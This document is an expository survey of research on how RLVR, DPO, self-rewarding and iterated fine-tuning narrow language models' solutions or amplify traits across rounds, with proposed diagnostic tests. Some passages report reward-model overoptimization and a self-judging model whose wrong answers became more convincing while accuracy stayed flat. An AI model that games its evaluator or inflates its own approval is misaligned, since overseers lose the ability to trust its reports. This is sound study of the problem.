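Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find solutions more reliably but doesn't give it new ones. The total number of problems solved isn't enough to establish this, because a model that learned to solve ten problems and forgot how to solve twenty would have the same total as one that learned none and forgot ten.

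### Gains hidden by larger losses

Chen and colleagues followed individual problems instead. Of 976 problems that were not in the training set, the base model failed 265 in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training set, the model solved 70 of these at least once. By the end of the run, it solved 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

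Some of these changes are noise. If a model's true chance of solving a problem is one in 256, it will fail all 256 attempts 37% of the time, and a later test may succeed even though the model hasn't changed. The trained model solved only 3 of the 38 problems in the final gains at least five times, while the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so a ratio of one to four shows a real decline. The evidence for new abilities is weaker and comes from a single run.

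Much of the damage came between the fifth and the twentieth pass, when average pass@1 on two harder problem sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of eight will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts, so more practice on it can't raise pass@256 but can still make the model's solutions more alike. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had just failed all eight times, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder sets.

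*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but less favorable result with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Training on hard problems raised pass@128 by 1.1 points on one set and 0.2 on another, and lowered it by 0.9 on a third. Training on easy problems lowered it on all three, by 1.8 to 4.7 points. When the researchers continued the run on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model solved more and more problems that the base model had never solved, but it stopped solving easier ones and its overall pass@128 fell.

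In another experiment, gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in *Flat-RLVR* and tested it on five sets of math problems. Averaged over the sets, the model lost the ability to solve 6.3% of all problems and gained the ability to solve 5.4%. The base model had solved 64%, so training lost about a tenth of the problems it could solve before. The net loss of 0.9 points is too small to mean much, because three of the sets have only 30 problems each and results varied by more than 0.9 points between runs.

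A much larger model showed no decline. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to a base model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training, then leveled off while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase, and still regard the knowledge from pretraining as an upper limit.

Size may explain the difference, but the procedure also differed. This run used a small KL penalty against a recent version of the model and raised the limit on answer length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Some of the early rise may also have come from learning how to present an answer, since the reward depended partly on format. Chen and colleagues found that a more lenient rule for locating the final answer raised their base model's scores on every test. Some problems that become solvable early in training may therefore be ones the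 base model could already work out but not present correctly.

### Why equally good solutions don't stay equally likely

With a KL penalty, an ideal run keeps the proportions among equally rewarded answers, just as retraining on people's picks does in theory. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show what happens when training simply maximizes the average reward. Let p be an answer's current probability and a its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. For any two answers i and j,

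rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Two correct answers have the same advantage. But the model learns from its own attempts, so if it uses one correct method three times as often as another, that method gets three times as much reinforcement in total.

Suppose a model solves a problem by setting up an equation in 30% of its attempts, solves it by working backward in 10%, and gets it wrong in the other 60%. The table shows the formula's results from these starting rates, with all wrong attempts counted as one answer.

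| Wrong | Equation | Working backward | Ratio of the two methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 |
| 5% | 87% | 8% | 11 to 1 |
| 1% | 95% | 4% | 24 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 74 to 1 |

Without the penalty, removing the errors also removes most of the variety among correct solutions, even though the program rewards both methods equally. This theorem, like the one about people's picks, assumes that training can adjust each answer's probability separately.

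Small samples make the problem worse. Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that if a model finds a correct solution in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts will not include it 92% of the time. In GRPO, the model learns nothing about a problem from a group with no correct attempt. But training on other problems still changes the same parameters, and may make the rare solution rarer. If the model finds a solution in only 0.2% of its attempts, a run of 20 passes with eight attempts each has a 73% chance of never producing it, even if its probability never falls.

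Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B for 1,000 rounds in each of three runs. On a set of olympiad-level problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, which is no larger than the usual difference between runs. According to the paper, the losses are concentrated among problems that the base model rarely solved. But the paper's counts conflict, because it lists 654 lost problems in that group and only 201 overall.

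### Lost at the first step

A model might stop using a solution because it can no longer carry it out or because it no longer starts it. Zhou and Li (2026) distinguished these causes in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, a player might begin with 4 × or with 5 −. A computer can list every solution, so the researchers could see which ones a model stopped finding.

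They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B and tested it on 150 new problems, with 320 attempts at each. The table shows that breadth rose early and then fell.

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% | 23% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 60% | 34% |
| 275 | 29% | 39% | 11% |

The base model scored low partly because fewer than 3% of its outputs were in a valid format, so step 50 is the fairer comparison point. The share of solutions the model found also fell, from 56% to 29%, on 58 problems that it solved at both step 50 and step 275, so harder problems don't account for the later fall.

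The researchers then wrote the opening for the model, giving only the first number and operation. At step 275, the model reached a solution through a chosen opening 1.8% of the time on its own and 21.2% of the time when they supplied the opening. With a supplied opening, it had succeeded only 11.3% of the time at step 50, so it had become better at finishing these solutions while starting fewer of them. It had used 28 openings at step 50 that it never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When given one of these, it still finished correctly 53% of the time.

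The loss still affects anyone who doesn't know which opening to supply. Of the problems the model solved at step 50 but not at step 275, 33 remained unsolved after 2,048 attempts each.

Countdown makes this result more likely because little work remains after the first step, while longer problems give a model more chances to go wrong later. Still, when Zhou and Li gave RLVR-trained models first calculations that only the base model had used, the trained models completed 85% of solutions on GSM8K and 71% on a harder set. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that, in arithmetic, RLVR changed which outputs the model produced rather than how it represented errors internally.

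A word problem from GSM8K illustrates the change. Henry plans to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than planned, drops 5, and has 110 left. The task is to find how many he baked last year, either by working backward from 110 or by setting up an equation. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model worked backward in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. After RLVR, the model did not work backward in any of 64 attempts, and 53 of its solutions used the same equation.

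### Narrowing toward the model's own habits

A program that checks only the final answer accepts a correct solution whether the model used equations or worked backward. Training moves the model's answers toward the evaluator's, but the method it ends up using depends partly on what the base model already tended to do. Selection by an accurate evaluator can therefore narrow a model without teaching it any of the evaluator's opinions.

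Nguyen and colleagues tested the role of earlier habits more directly with a network that classifies handwritten digits. They first trained it on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then applied RLVR. The range of images it could classify correctly within k tries shrank. It didn't shrink when they applied RLVR, with the same program and rewards, to a network with random starting values. A digit classifier is very different from a language model, but the result supports the idea that the starting point matters.

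A checking program's rules can still introduce preferences. Tang and colleagues found that when their format rule didn't require the model to stop after its answer, the model went on to produce long stretches of garbled text. In the later stages of training, they replaced the program with a judge model that compared answers with a reference, because correct answers to harder problems can take many forms. A judge model can make mistakes that a simple program wouldn't.

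### Remedies and what they cost

Several groups have tried to keep rare solutions alive during training. The table compares each remedy with a similar run without it.

| Remedy | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Base model's pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after 5 passes instead of 20 (Chen and colleagues) | 38.9% → 36.0% | 77.9% → 79.4% | 80.9% |
| Skip problems the model already solves often (Chen and colleagues) | 38.9% → 37.1% | 77.9% → 81.1% | 80.9% |
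| Penalize change on problems the base model rarely solves (Zhou) | 25.1% → 29.0% | 68.3% → 73.0% | 69.1% |
| Favor parameter settings where small changes matter little (Kim and colleagues) | 15.6% → 15.2% | 64.8% → 67.3% | 64.0% |

In the first two rows, which are for Minerva, the comparison run already gave correct attempts less weight to protect variety, so ordinary RLVR would look worse.

Zhou's method is the only one in the table that improved both measures. Before training on a problem, it draws eight attempts from the base model. If none is correct, it replaces the usual training on that problem with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the base model. The method required only about 1% more generated attempts, but the result comes from one model family.

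The method from Kim and colleagues cut the share of lost problems from 6.3% to 2.8% and raised the share of new ones from 5.4% to 6.3%, with almost no extra computing time. It had a larger drawback on programming problems, where pass@1 fell from 56.7% to 54.5%. Pass@256 on those problems rose from 85.6% to 89.6% but stayed below the base model's 91.5%.

Sinha and colleagues divide the reward by the share of attempts in the group that reached the same outcome. Rare good outcomes then get a larger reward, which in theory makes each outcome's probability proportional to its original reward. In a small artificial task with four equally good regions, their method found all four, while GRPO converged on one. For math problems with a single right answer, every correct attempt ends in the same outcome, so developers would first have to define what counts as a different route.

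Some lost solutions can also be recovered after training. Zhou and Li blended some of the later layers of their step-275 Countdown model with the same layers from step 50. On 100 problems, the share of solutions found rose from 11% to 15%, with no loss of accuracy. Drawing half of the attempts from the step-50 model raised the share to 21%, but pass@1 fell from 28% to 16%. Asking the model to try a different method hardly helped.

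Training on worked examples preserved far more variety than RLVR did. When Zhou and Li fine-tuned a similar model on several solutions per problem, it found 71% of all solutions, compared with 27% for a model trained with GRPO. The fine-tuned model's pass@1 was lower (33% versus 43%), and the method needs a source of alternative solutions. The share of solutions found rose from 47% with one solution per training problem to 77% with eight.

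## Chat models trained for several rounds

RLVR repeats its training loop many times, but its evaluator has no opinions for the model to learn. Most experiments with opinionated evaluators trained a chat model only once. A leaning too weak to matter after one round could still grow if each model learned from the one before it, so several groups have trained chat models for multiple rounds and tracked what changed.

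### Seven traits passed from model to model

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits and then had each model learn from its predecessor. The traits were mystical bliss, faith in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's stock, and misalignment, which here meant giving harmful advice. "Idempotent" in the title means that repeating an operation has no further effect.

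In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a chat model on a small set of examples that showed the trait. This seed model answered questions about everyday dilemmas, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original chat model on its answers. They then trained each new copy on the previous copy's answers. Nobody selected among the answers, so this was the same kind of loop as in model collapse, except that the researchers tracked a trait through it.

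GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each model's answers to 12 questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

Most traits faded or stayed level. Faith in luck grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples and each later model from 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it had almost vanished by the sixth round. Larger datasets made traits last longer but didn't strengthen them. In some runs, bliss stayed level for 20 rounds.

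In a second experiment, the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate AI-written web pages that end up in training data. Only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment.

The researchers repeated some of the fine-tuning runs in which a trait had grown. With the same seed model but new random draws, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats. Hopelessness grew in 36 of 60 repeats, and the other traits in 7 of 110. When the researchers also retrained the seed model, the trait grew in one of 170. That last figure may understate how reliably traits grow. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 18 seed examples raised the score from about 5 to over 80, so some retrained seed models never acquired the trait and had nothing to amplify.

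Growth also tended to ruin the model. One model reached almost the maximum score for faith in luck, but its answers were mostly strings of emojis.

These results don't rule out amplification in other settings. Roe and colleagues cite an experiment by Ze Wang and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-2's political bias grew as the model trained repeatedly on its own political articles.

### When preference training amplifies a trait

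Traits grew much more reliably under DPO. Roe and colleagues tested four traits on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the initial model. When each round continued training the latest model, bliss and faith in luck rose strongly across a wide range of settings, contempt for humanity rose moderately, and misalignment hardly rose. When each round started again from the initial model, the traits mostly didn't grow.

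The evaluator in this experiment was a fixed rule that always rated the newer model's answer as better. Nobody read the answers, and the rule did not depend on what they said about luck. It rewarded whatever distinguished the latest model from the initial one. Roe and colleagues meant it to represent users whose tastes follow the model they use, but they acknowledge that real users may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme. The experiment shows what such preferences would do to a model, but it does not show that people have them.

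The exponential formula helps explain why continuing matters. If the latest model gives an answer twice as often as the initial model does, that answer appears twice as often among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones. An ideal DPO run treats the logarithm of this ratio as the answer's reward, so

new probability ∝ starting probability × (latest probability / initial probability)^(1/β)

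The starting probability comes from whichever model the round begins with. Suppose the initial model appeals to luck in 10% of its answers and the seed model in 20%. With β = 1, treating all answers that appeal to luck alike, the share changes as follows:

| Rounds after the seed model | Each round continues from the latest model | Each round restarts from the initial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
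| 1 | 36% | 20% |
| 2 | 74% | 20% |
| 3 | 99% | 20% |

When training continues, the latest model moves further from the initial one in every round, which makes the next push stronger.

By the same formula, restarting is not a complete safeguard. With β = 0.5, an ideal run that restarts every round would also go from 20% to 99% in three rounds. Roe and colleagues used values of β from 0.025 to 0.4, so their restarted models should have changed a great deal if training had reached its optimum. It probably stopped well short, because most runs used at most 160 pairs per round and showed each pair to the model once. The only restarted setup in which a trait grew combined a larger dataset with a constant learning rate, and the growth stopped after the second round.

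The researchers found no significant amplification when they kept training a single model on its own documents without restarting, so continuing from the latest model isn't enough by itself either. The comparison with an older model seems to cause the amplification. Traits still grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of from the initial model.

### A stronger trait with more varied wording

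Roe and colleagues also measured whether the outputs became more predictable as the trait grew. Their measure, the branching factor, is essentially the model's perplexity on its own outputs:

branching factor = exp(average of −ln(probability of each token))

In the continuing DPO runs on luck, the branching factor at first rose along with the trait. A model can therefore move toward a view without its outputs becoming less varied. In three runs with many pairs and a small β, the answers became much less coherent, and the branching factor fell sharply after the second or third round.

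However, the branching factor can miss a loss of ideas. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) found that one set of models was less predictable from token to token than another but solved fewer science questions in 16 attempts. *REI* (2026) found that when models were trained to propose machine-learning research, their wording stayed varied over 50 steps of reinforcement learning, but their proposals narrowed to one of five kinds of idea.

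The rise in branching factor shows that the lucky models hadn't collapsed into repeating a stock phrase, but they may still have been expressing one outlook in many ways. The trait scores measure default answers, so they don't show whether these models could have given sober advice on request.

### Repeated RLHF with a simulated rater

In RLHF, the language model may learn to give answers that the reward model scores highly but the raters would dislike. Researchers call this overoptimization. A common remedy is to collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model and run RLHF again.

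Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated training over four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every setup. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. In each round, it compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a much smaller reward model on its choices. They then trained a 410-million-parameter language model using the smaller model's reward. Because the gold model could score every answer, they could compare the learned reward with the "true" one throughout.

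In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar distances. The gap between the learned and gold rewards shrank each round because the new comparisons covered the kinds of answers the model had begun to give. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

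Keeping the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. The choice of starting model mattered too:

- **Restarting from the original fine-tuned model** was the most reliable option, and results improved with each round.
- **Continuing from the latest model** was the least reliable. The model overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, which left the model with too little variety to explore better answers.
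- **Starting partway between** the previous round's starting model and its trained model gave steady improvement, especially with a larger reward model. It couldn't rescue the runs that had gone most badly wrong.

Together with the DPO results, this makes restarting the best-supported safeguard against changes that build up in a model's weights. But Wolf and colleagues note that restarting limits what continued optimization could achieve.

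Restarting doesn't protect a model from its evaluator's mistakes, because the comparisons containing them are kept from round to round. In this experiment, the gold model was right by definition. If it had favored a false belief, the chat model would have learned that belief more accurately from better reward models, much as repeated filtering moves a model toward the center of what its checker prefers. The shrinking gap therefore measures how accurately the training loop passes on the evaluator's preferences.

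### Models that grade their own answers

Yuan and colleagues (2024) introduced a self-rewarding method in which the model is its own evaluator. The model writes several answers to each prompt and grades them. DPO then trains it to prefer its highest-scoring answer over its lowest-scoring one, and the updated model writes and grades the next batch.

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3.1 8B through four rounds of this training. They had GPT-4o-mini score the preferred and rejected answers so that changes in the model's own grading wouldn't affect the comparison. The gap in quality between the two shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of them became much more alike. This is partly good, since the rejected answers had improved. But as the two answers become more alike, they provide a weaker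 training signal for DPO, and training stalls.

Their remedy takes most rejected answers from the initial model. It raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat answers, from 19.7% to 29.4%, with about the same amount of computing. However, the setup is much like the one in which traits grew in the experiments by Roe and colleagues. In both, newer answers are preferred to the initial model's, and each round continues from the latest model. The remedy still requires a judge to score the newer answer higher, but a judge that shares the model's leaning might not stop that leaning from growing.

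*DIVE* (2025) used six measures to track diversity in every round of iterative self-improvement. The standard method produced less varied outputs than a version designed to preserve diversity, and the difference grew with each round. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that when a model also writes its own training questions, the questions increasingly repeat those from earlier rounds.

Higher scores don't necessarily mean better answers. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that three rounds of standard self-rewarding produced limited gains, and suggested that some of the apparent improvement came from a bias toward longer answers.

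*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simplified loop in which a model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and then rescales them, as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would. After three rounds, the cookery model that answers "no" to the searing question 60% of the time would answer "no" 96% of the time, but if it had started at 40%, it would end at 4%.

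### More convincing wrong answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides the clearest multi-round evidence that a model can move toward an evaluator's mistakes. Qwen3 models answered school math problems, judged their own answers without seeing the correct ones, and were trained with DPO on those judgments. The required answer format kept accuracy low by preventing the models from writing out any working. Zhou separately checked the answers against the answer key but did not use the results in training.

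For the model with 4 billion parameters, the share of answers it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were actually correct went from 21% to 20%. In a longer test on 128 problems, the share judged correct stayed near 90% through five rounds, and accuracy remained flat.

The model's wrong answers became more convincing after training. To check that the model had not simply become a more lenient judge, Zhou had the original version grade wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. Judges from other companies also accepted more of the later wrong answers. The share rose from 48% to 57% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and from 76% to 92% for Google's Gemma 3 12B. Adding more judges gives little protection if they all tend to accept the same mistakes.

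When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, approval didn't become inflated and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points. So the judge's verdicts caused the problem, rather than DPO or repetition alone.

The damage depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with:

approval rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

When Zhou let the model reason before answering, it was right about 84% of the time and was overrated by only 9 percentage points. A model that accurate can be overrated by at most 16 points, whereas one that is right 20% of the time can be overrated by up to 80.

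Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was given also helped, cutting the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to about 1%. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted no wrong answers throughout training.

The model in this experiment moved toward an evaluator's false beliefs, but the experiment doesn't show that it narrowed. It learned different wrong answers, and because its accuracy barely changed, these figures don't suggest that it lost correct ones.

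### Do judges prefer their own style?

If a judge model favors its own way of writing, repeated training on its choices might spread that style. There is good evidence for the preference, but not for the spread. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between their own answers and other models' answers of similar quality. They counted a choice only if the judge made it in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often the same judge chose a given answer when neither was its own.

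Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42%. Two other AI models judged which answers were equally good, so their preferences may have affected the results.

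Other measurements also suggest that capable judges have stylistic biases. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found self-preference in models trained to reason before answering, and *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models favored the styles of particular language models.

All of this evidence comes from a single round, so it shows which answers a judge prefers but not whether a model trained on those preferences for several rounds would adopt the judge's style. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier research on judges. Xu and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing this, with evidence that a model's bias toward its own writing grows as it repeatedly revises its answers, a process called self-refinement. A direct test would be to train one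 copy of a model on a self-favoring judge's choices and another on a neutral judge's, then compare their styles after each round.

### Learning from a copy that has seen the answer

Self-distillation uses a model as its own teacher. In the version that Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied, the model attempts a problem several times and a program identifies the correct attempts. A slowly updated copy of the model is given one of these correct solutions and acts as the teacher. The model learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token of its own attempts. As in RLVR, training is one continuous run in which the model keeps generating new outputs.

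Unlike an ideal RLVR run with a KL penalty, self-distillation can change the proportions among correct solutions even in theory, because the teacher favors attempts that resemble the solution it has seen:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(average boost / (1 + β))

The boost is the logarithm of how many times more likely an attempt becomes once the teacher is given a correct solution. Suppose a model solves a problem with an equation three times as often as by working backward, and being shown either method quadruples the teacher's odds of using it. Three quarters of the correct solutions shown to the teacher use the equation, so training with β = 0 raises the ratio of equation solutions to backward ones from 3:1 to 6:1. A second round, using solutions from the changed model, raises it to about 16:1, even though both methods are equally correct.

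The experiments compared self-distillation with GRPO on four sets of science questions. The table gives average scores for the version with one solution per teacher.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, self-distillation | Pass@16, GRPO | Pass@16, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.9% | 72.7% | 83.6% | 78.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 62.0% | 69.1% | 84.0% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation did better on the first attempt, but further attempts helped it less. These scores compare the two training methods, so they don't show how many problems either model lost the ability to solve relative to its base model.

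The researchers also trained small models to find paths through a graph, where they could count the different kinds of route each model used. Self-distilled models used the fewest kinds and failed almost completely on harder graphs that required less common routes. The students still settled on a narrow range of routes when the teacher was shown a more varied set of correct solutions from other models.

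## How to tell narrowing from improvement

A loop that improves a model and a loop that narrows it can look alike during training, because in both cases the evaluator approves more and more answers. The table compares nine experiments from the earlier sections. An outside standard is any measure that the evaluator did not set.

| Experiment | Evaluator | Rounds | Moved toward the evaluator? | Variety fell? | Other answers still obtainable? | Better by an outside standard? |
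|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, Wikipedia text | none | 9 | no evaluator | yes | not tested | no |
| Ferbach and colleagues, reward for confidence | image classifier | 10 | yes | yes, between classes | not tested | single images yes, the whole collection no |
| Yi and colleagues, simulated regression | biased checker | 60 | yes | not measured | not tested | no, it settled at the checker's error |
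| Dierking and colleagues, Llama-3.1 with SFT | fixed rule | 1 | yes | yes, across questions | rarely, until a repair | no standard exists |
| Qiu and colleagues, 100 simulated people | people who also learn from the model | 200 | they converged together | yes | not tested | no standard exists |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Think | developers, then a program | SFT and DPO once, then repeated RLVR | not measured | yes | fewer correct answers on TruthfulQA | yes on math and code, no on TruthfulQA |
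| Zhou and Li, Countdown | program | 275 | yes | rose, then fell | often, with a supplied opening | yes |
| Roe and colleagues, continuing DPO | rule favoring the newest model | several | yes | rose at first | not tested | no standard exists |
| *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, school math | the model itself | up to 5 | yes | not measured | not tested | no |

Models moved toward a fixed evaluator in every study that measured it, so this movement alone can't distinguish improvement from narrowing. Accuracy depended on whether the evaluator could identify correct answers. Arithmetic accuracy rose when a program checked the answers, but not when a model judged its own.

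The number of rounds seems to matter less than how strongly each round favors some answers over others and whether it continues from the latest model. After a single round of one-sided SFT, models picked the trained side by default on nearly every question. When models retrained on their own answers without selection, in some runs for 20 rounds, most traits faded or held steady.

Only three of the nine experiments tested whether the model could still give other answers. As a result, there is the least evidence about the most serious kind of narrowing, in which a model can no longer give some good answers even when asked for them.

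### Scoring against a standard the evaluator did not set

If an editor's choices have improved a model's advice on roasting chicken, measuring the chicken's temperature should confirm it. This is the most direct test of improvement, and it also guards against assuming that a model trained on more data knows more. Feng and colleagues trained a model on unchecked answers to matrix problems, using 50 times as much data as the model that wrote those answers had. The new model still scored worse than the original when both were compared with the exact solutions.

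The test misleads if the standard isn't separate from the training. Karouzos and colleagues searched Olmo's post-training data for word sequences that also appeared in their test questions. They found an overlap of 2% or less for nine of the 15 tasks, but 7% to 30% for the other six, including HumanEval and IFEval. High scores on those six could partly reflect memorization, although the diversity results followed the same pattern in both groups of tasks.

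Accuracy can also stay level while outputs become less varied. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case from Pandey (2026) in which an AI system's accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of testing while the diversity of its outputs fell to less than a sixth of its original level.

### Measuring variety among acceptable answers only

Leaving bad answers out of the comparison, as was done with the Olmo models, separates narrowing from the removal of errors. The result depends heavily on who decides which answers are bad. If the editor who trained the model also decides this, the views she rejects never count as losses, and the model will seem not to have narrowed at all.

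Majority voting offers an indirect check. The model answers a question many times, and its most common answer counts as the final one. Karouzos and colleagues found that voting over 16 attempts raised the Olmo base model's score on GSM8K by 24 points and the final Think model's by only 0.4. But Think was already right 93% of the time, so it could have gained at most 7 points. Comparing equally accurate models is fairer. Two Olmo versions each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first try. Voting added 15 points for the one with more varied correct answers and 7 points for the other.

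Voting shows only whether a model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. A model could make scattered mistakes and still use the same method every time it succeeds.

### Asking questions the evaluator gets wrong

A model that copies the evaluator and a model that finds the truth give the same answers when the evaluator is right, so we can distinguish them only on questions the evaluator gets wrong.

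Suppose the cookery editor is right about 950 of 1,000 questions and wrong about 50. The base model answers 70% of each group correctly. After training, it answers 90% of the 950 correctly but only 10% of the 50. Its overall accuracy rises from 70% to 86%, which hides the drop from 35 correct answers to 5 on the questions the editor gets wrong.

For this test, developers need to compare the model's answers before and after training, because a wrong answer may predate the training. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered the accuracy of every Olmo version, including the base model, because the most common answer was often the misconception. Questions with several tempting wrong answers also help, because a model that has only become less reliable will spread its mistakes among them, while one that has copied its evaluator will favor the evaluator's mistake.

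The known mistakes may not be typical of the rest. Web pages about cooking often debunk the idea that searing seals in juices, so a model may be less likely to learn that mistake than an obscure one that nobody has thought to test.

### Trying to recover the missing answers

An answer that has vanished from a model's default behavior may come back if someone asks for it or draws more samples. Jain and colleagues asked three models for metaphors about time, and by default most of the metaphors involved rivers. When the researchers specified what kind of difference they wanted, such as a new tone or theme, the metaphors covered 1.6 to 3.5 times as large an area on a map of meanings.

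Failure to find an answer is weaker evidence. If an answer doesn't appear in n samples, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 256 failures, it could be as high as about 1.2%. To show that it is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 samples without a success.

Recovering a missing answer can also be misleading, because a detailed instruction can contain most of the answer and extra training can teach it afresh. One safeguard is to give the same extra training to a model that could never produce the answer. If the model trained on approved outputs relearns it much faster, some of the old ability probably survived.

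*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model. But the models had a teacher's help in reaching the new solutions, so the result doesn't show that a training loop without a teacher would find them.

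### Following the trend over rounds

Comparing only the first and last models can miss a peak in between, as in the egg example. An early gain followed by a decline is a warning sign of a biased evaluator, but too little data per round can produce the same curve.

The evaluator may change as well. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, users' tastes and the model's outputs influence each other until both settle. Approval could rise throughout this process even if the outputs were no better by the users' original tastes. Developers can check for this by keeping the comparisons users made at the start and scoring every later model with a reward model fitted only to those comparisons.

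A 20-round run is also more likely than a five-round run to cross Roe and colleagues' 15-point amplification threshold by chance, so a fair comparison needs runs of equal length, repeated with new random draws.

A single score may not show the damage. In one of Roe and colleagues' DPO runs, the judge model's coherence rating fell only a little, while the average sentence had become drastically shorter by the fourth round. Ordinary perplexity can even improve when a model starts repeating itself, because repetition is easy to predict. Roe and colleagues therefore also calculated perplexity on short blocks of text, leaving out the earlier text that would make the repetition predictable.

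### A proposed test with two opposite evaluators

The next test is an inference from these cases, and none of the studies described here ran it in full. Developers would train two copies of the same model under evaluators with opposite errors, keeping everything else the same. If the copies agree and an outside standard shows that they are right, training led to the correct answer despite the evaluators' errors. If each copy ends up with its own evaluator's error, training passed that error on to the model.

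The model's answers about boiling eggs average two minutes too long. Editor A's preferred time is one minute too short, and editor B's is one minute too long. As in the earlier example, 70% of the gap between the model's average and the editor's preferred time remains after each round.

| Round | Copy trained by A | Copy trained by B | Gap between copies | Share of the editors' difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
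| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.70 | 0.60 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 1.31 | 66% |
| 5 | −0.50 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 83% |
| 10 | −0.92 | 1.03 | 1.94 | 97% |
| no limit | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 100% |

The last column comes from a simple ratio:

share copied = gap between the copies / gap between the evaluators

After three rounds, A's copy is almost exactly right, and a developer who had trained only that copy would consider the training a success. Comparing it with the second copy shows that the editors' own figures already account for much of where each model stands. If the copies had instead ended at −0.05 and 0.05, that share would be only 5%, and both would be close to the truth. That could happen if the editors' mistakes were scattered misclicks rather than the result of a consistent belief, or if reliable data outweighed their choices.

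For questions without numerical answers, the two evaluators can be wrong about different questions. Suppose A gets 20 questions wrong that B gets right, and after training, A's copy repeats A's mistake on 17 of them while B's copy makes the same mistake on 3. B's copy shows how often the model makes these mistakes without A choosing its training outputs, so A's choices account for about 14 of the 17. Another 20 questions that only B gets wrong would test B's influence in the same way.

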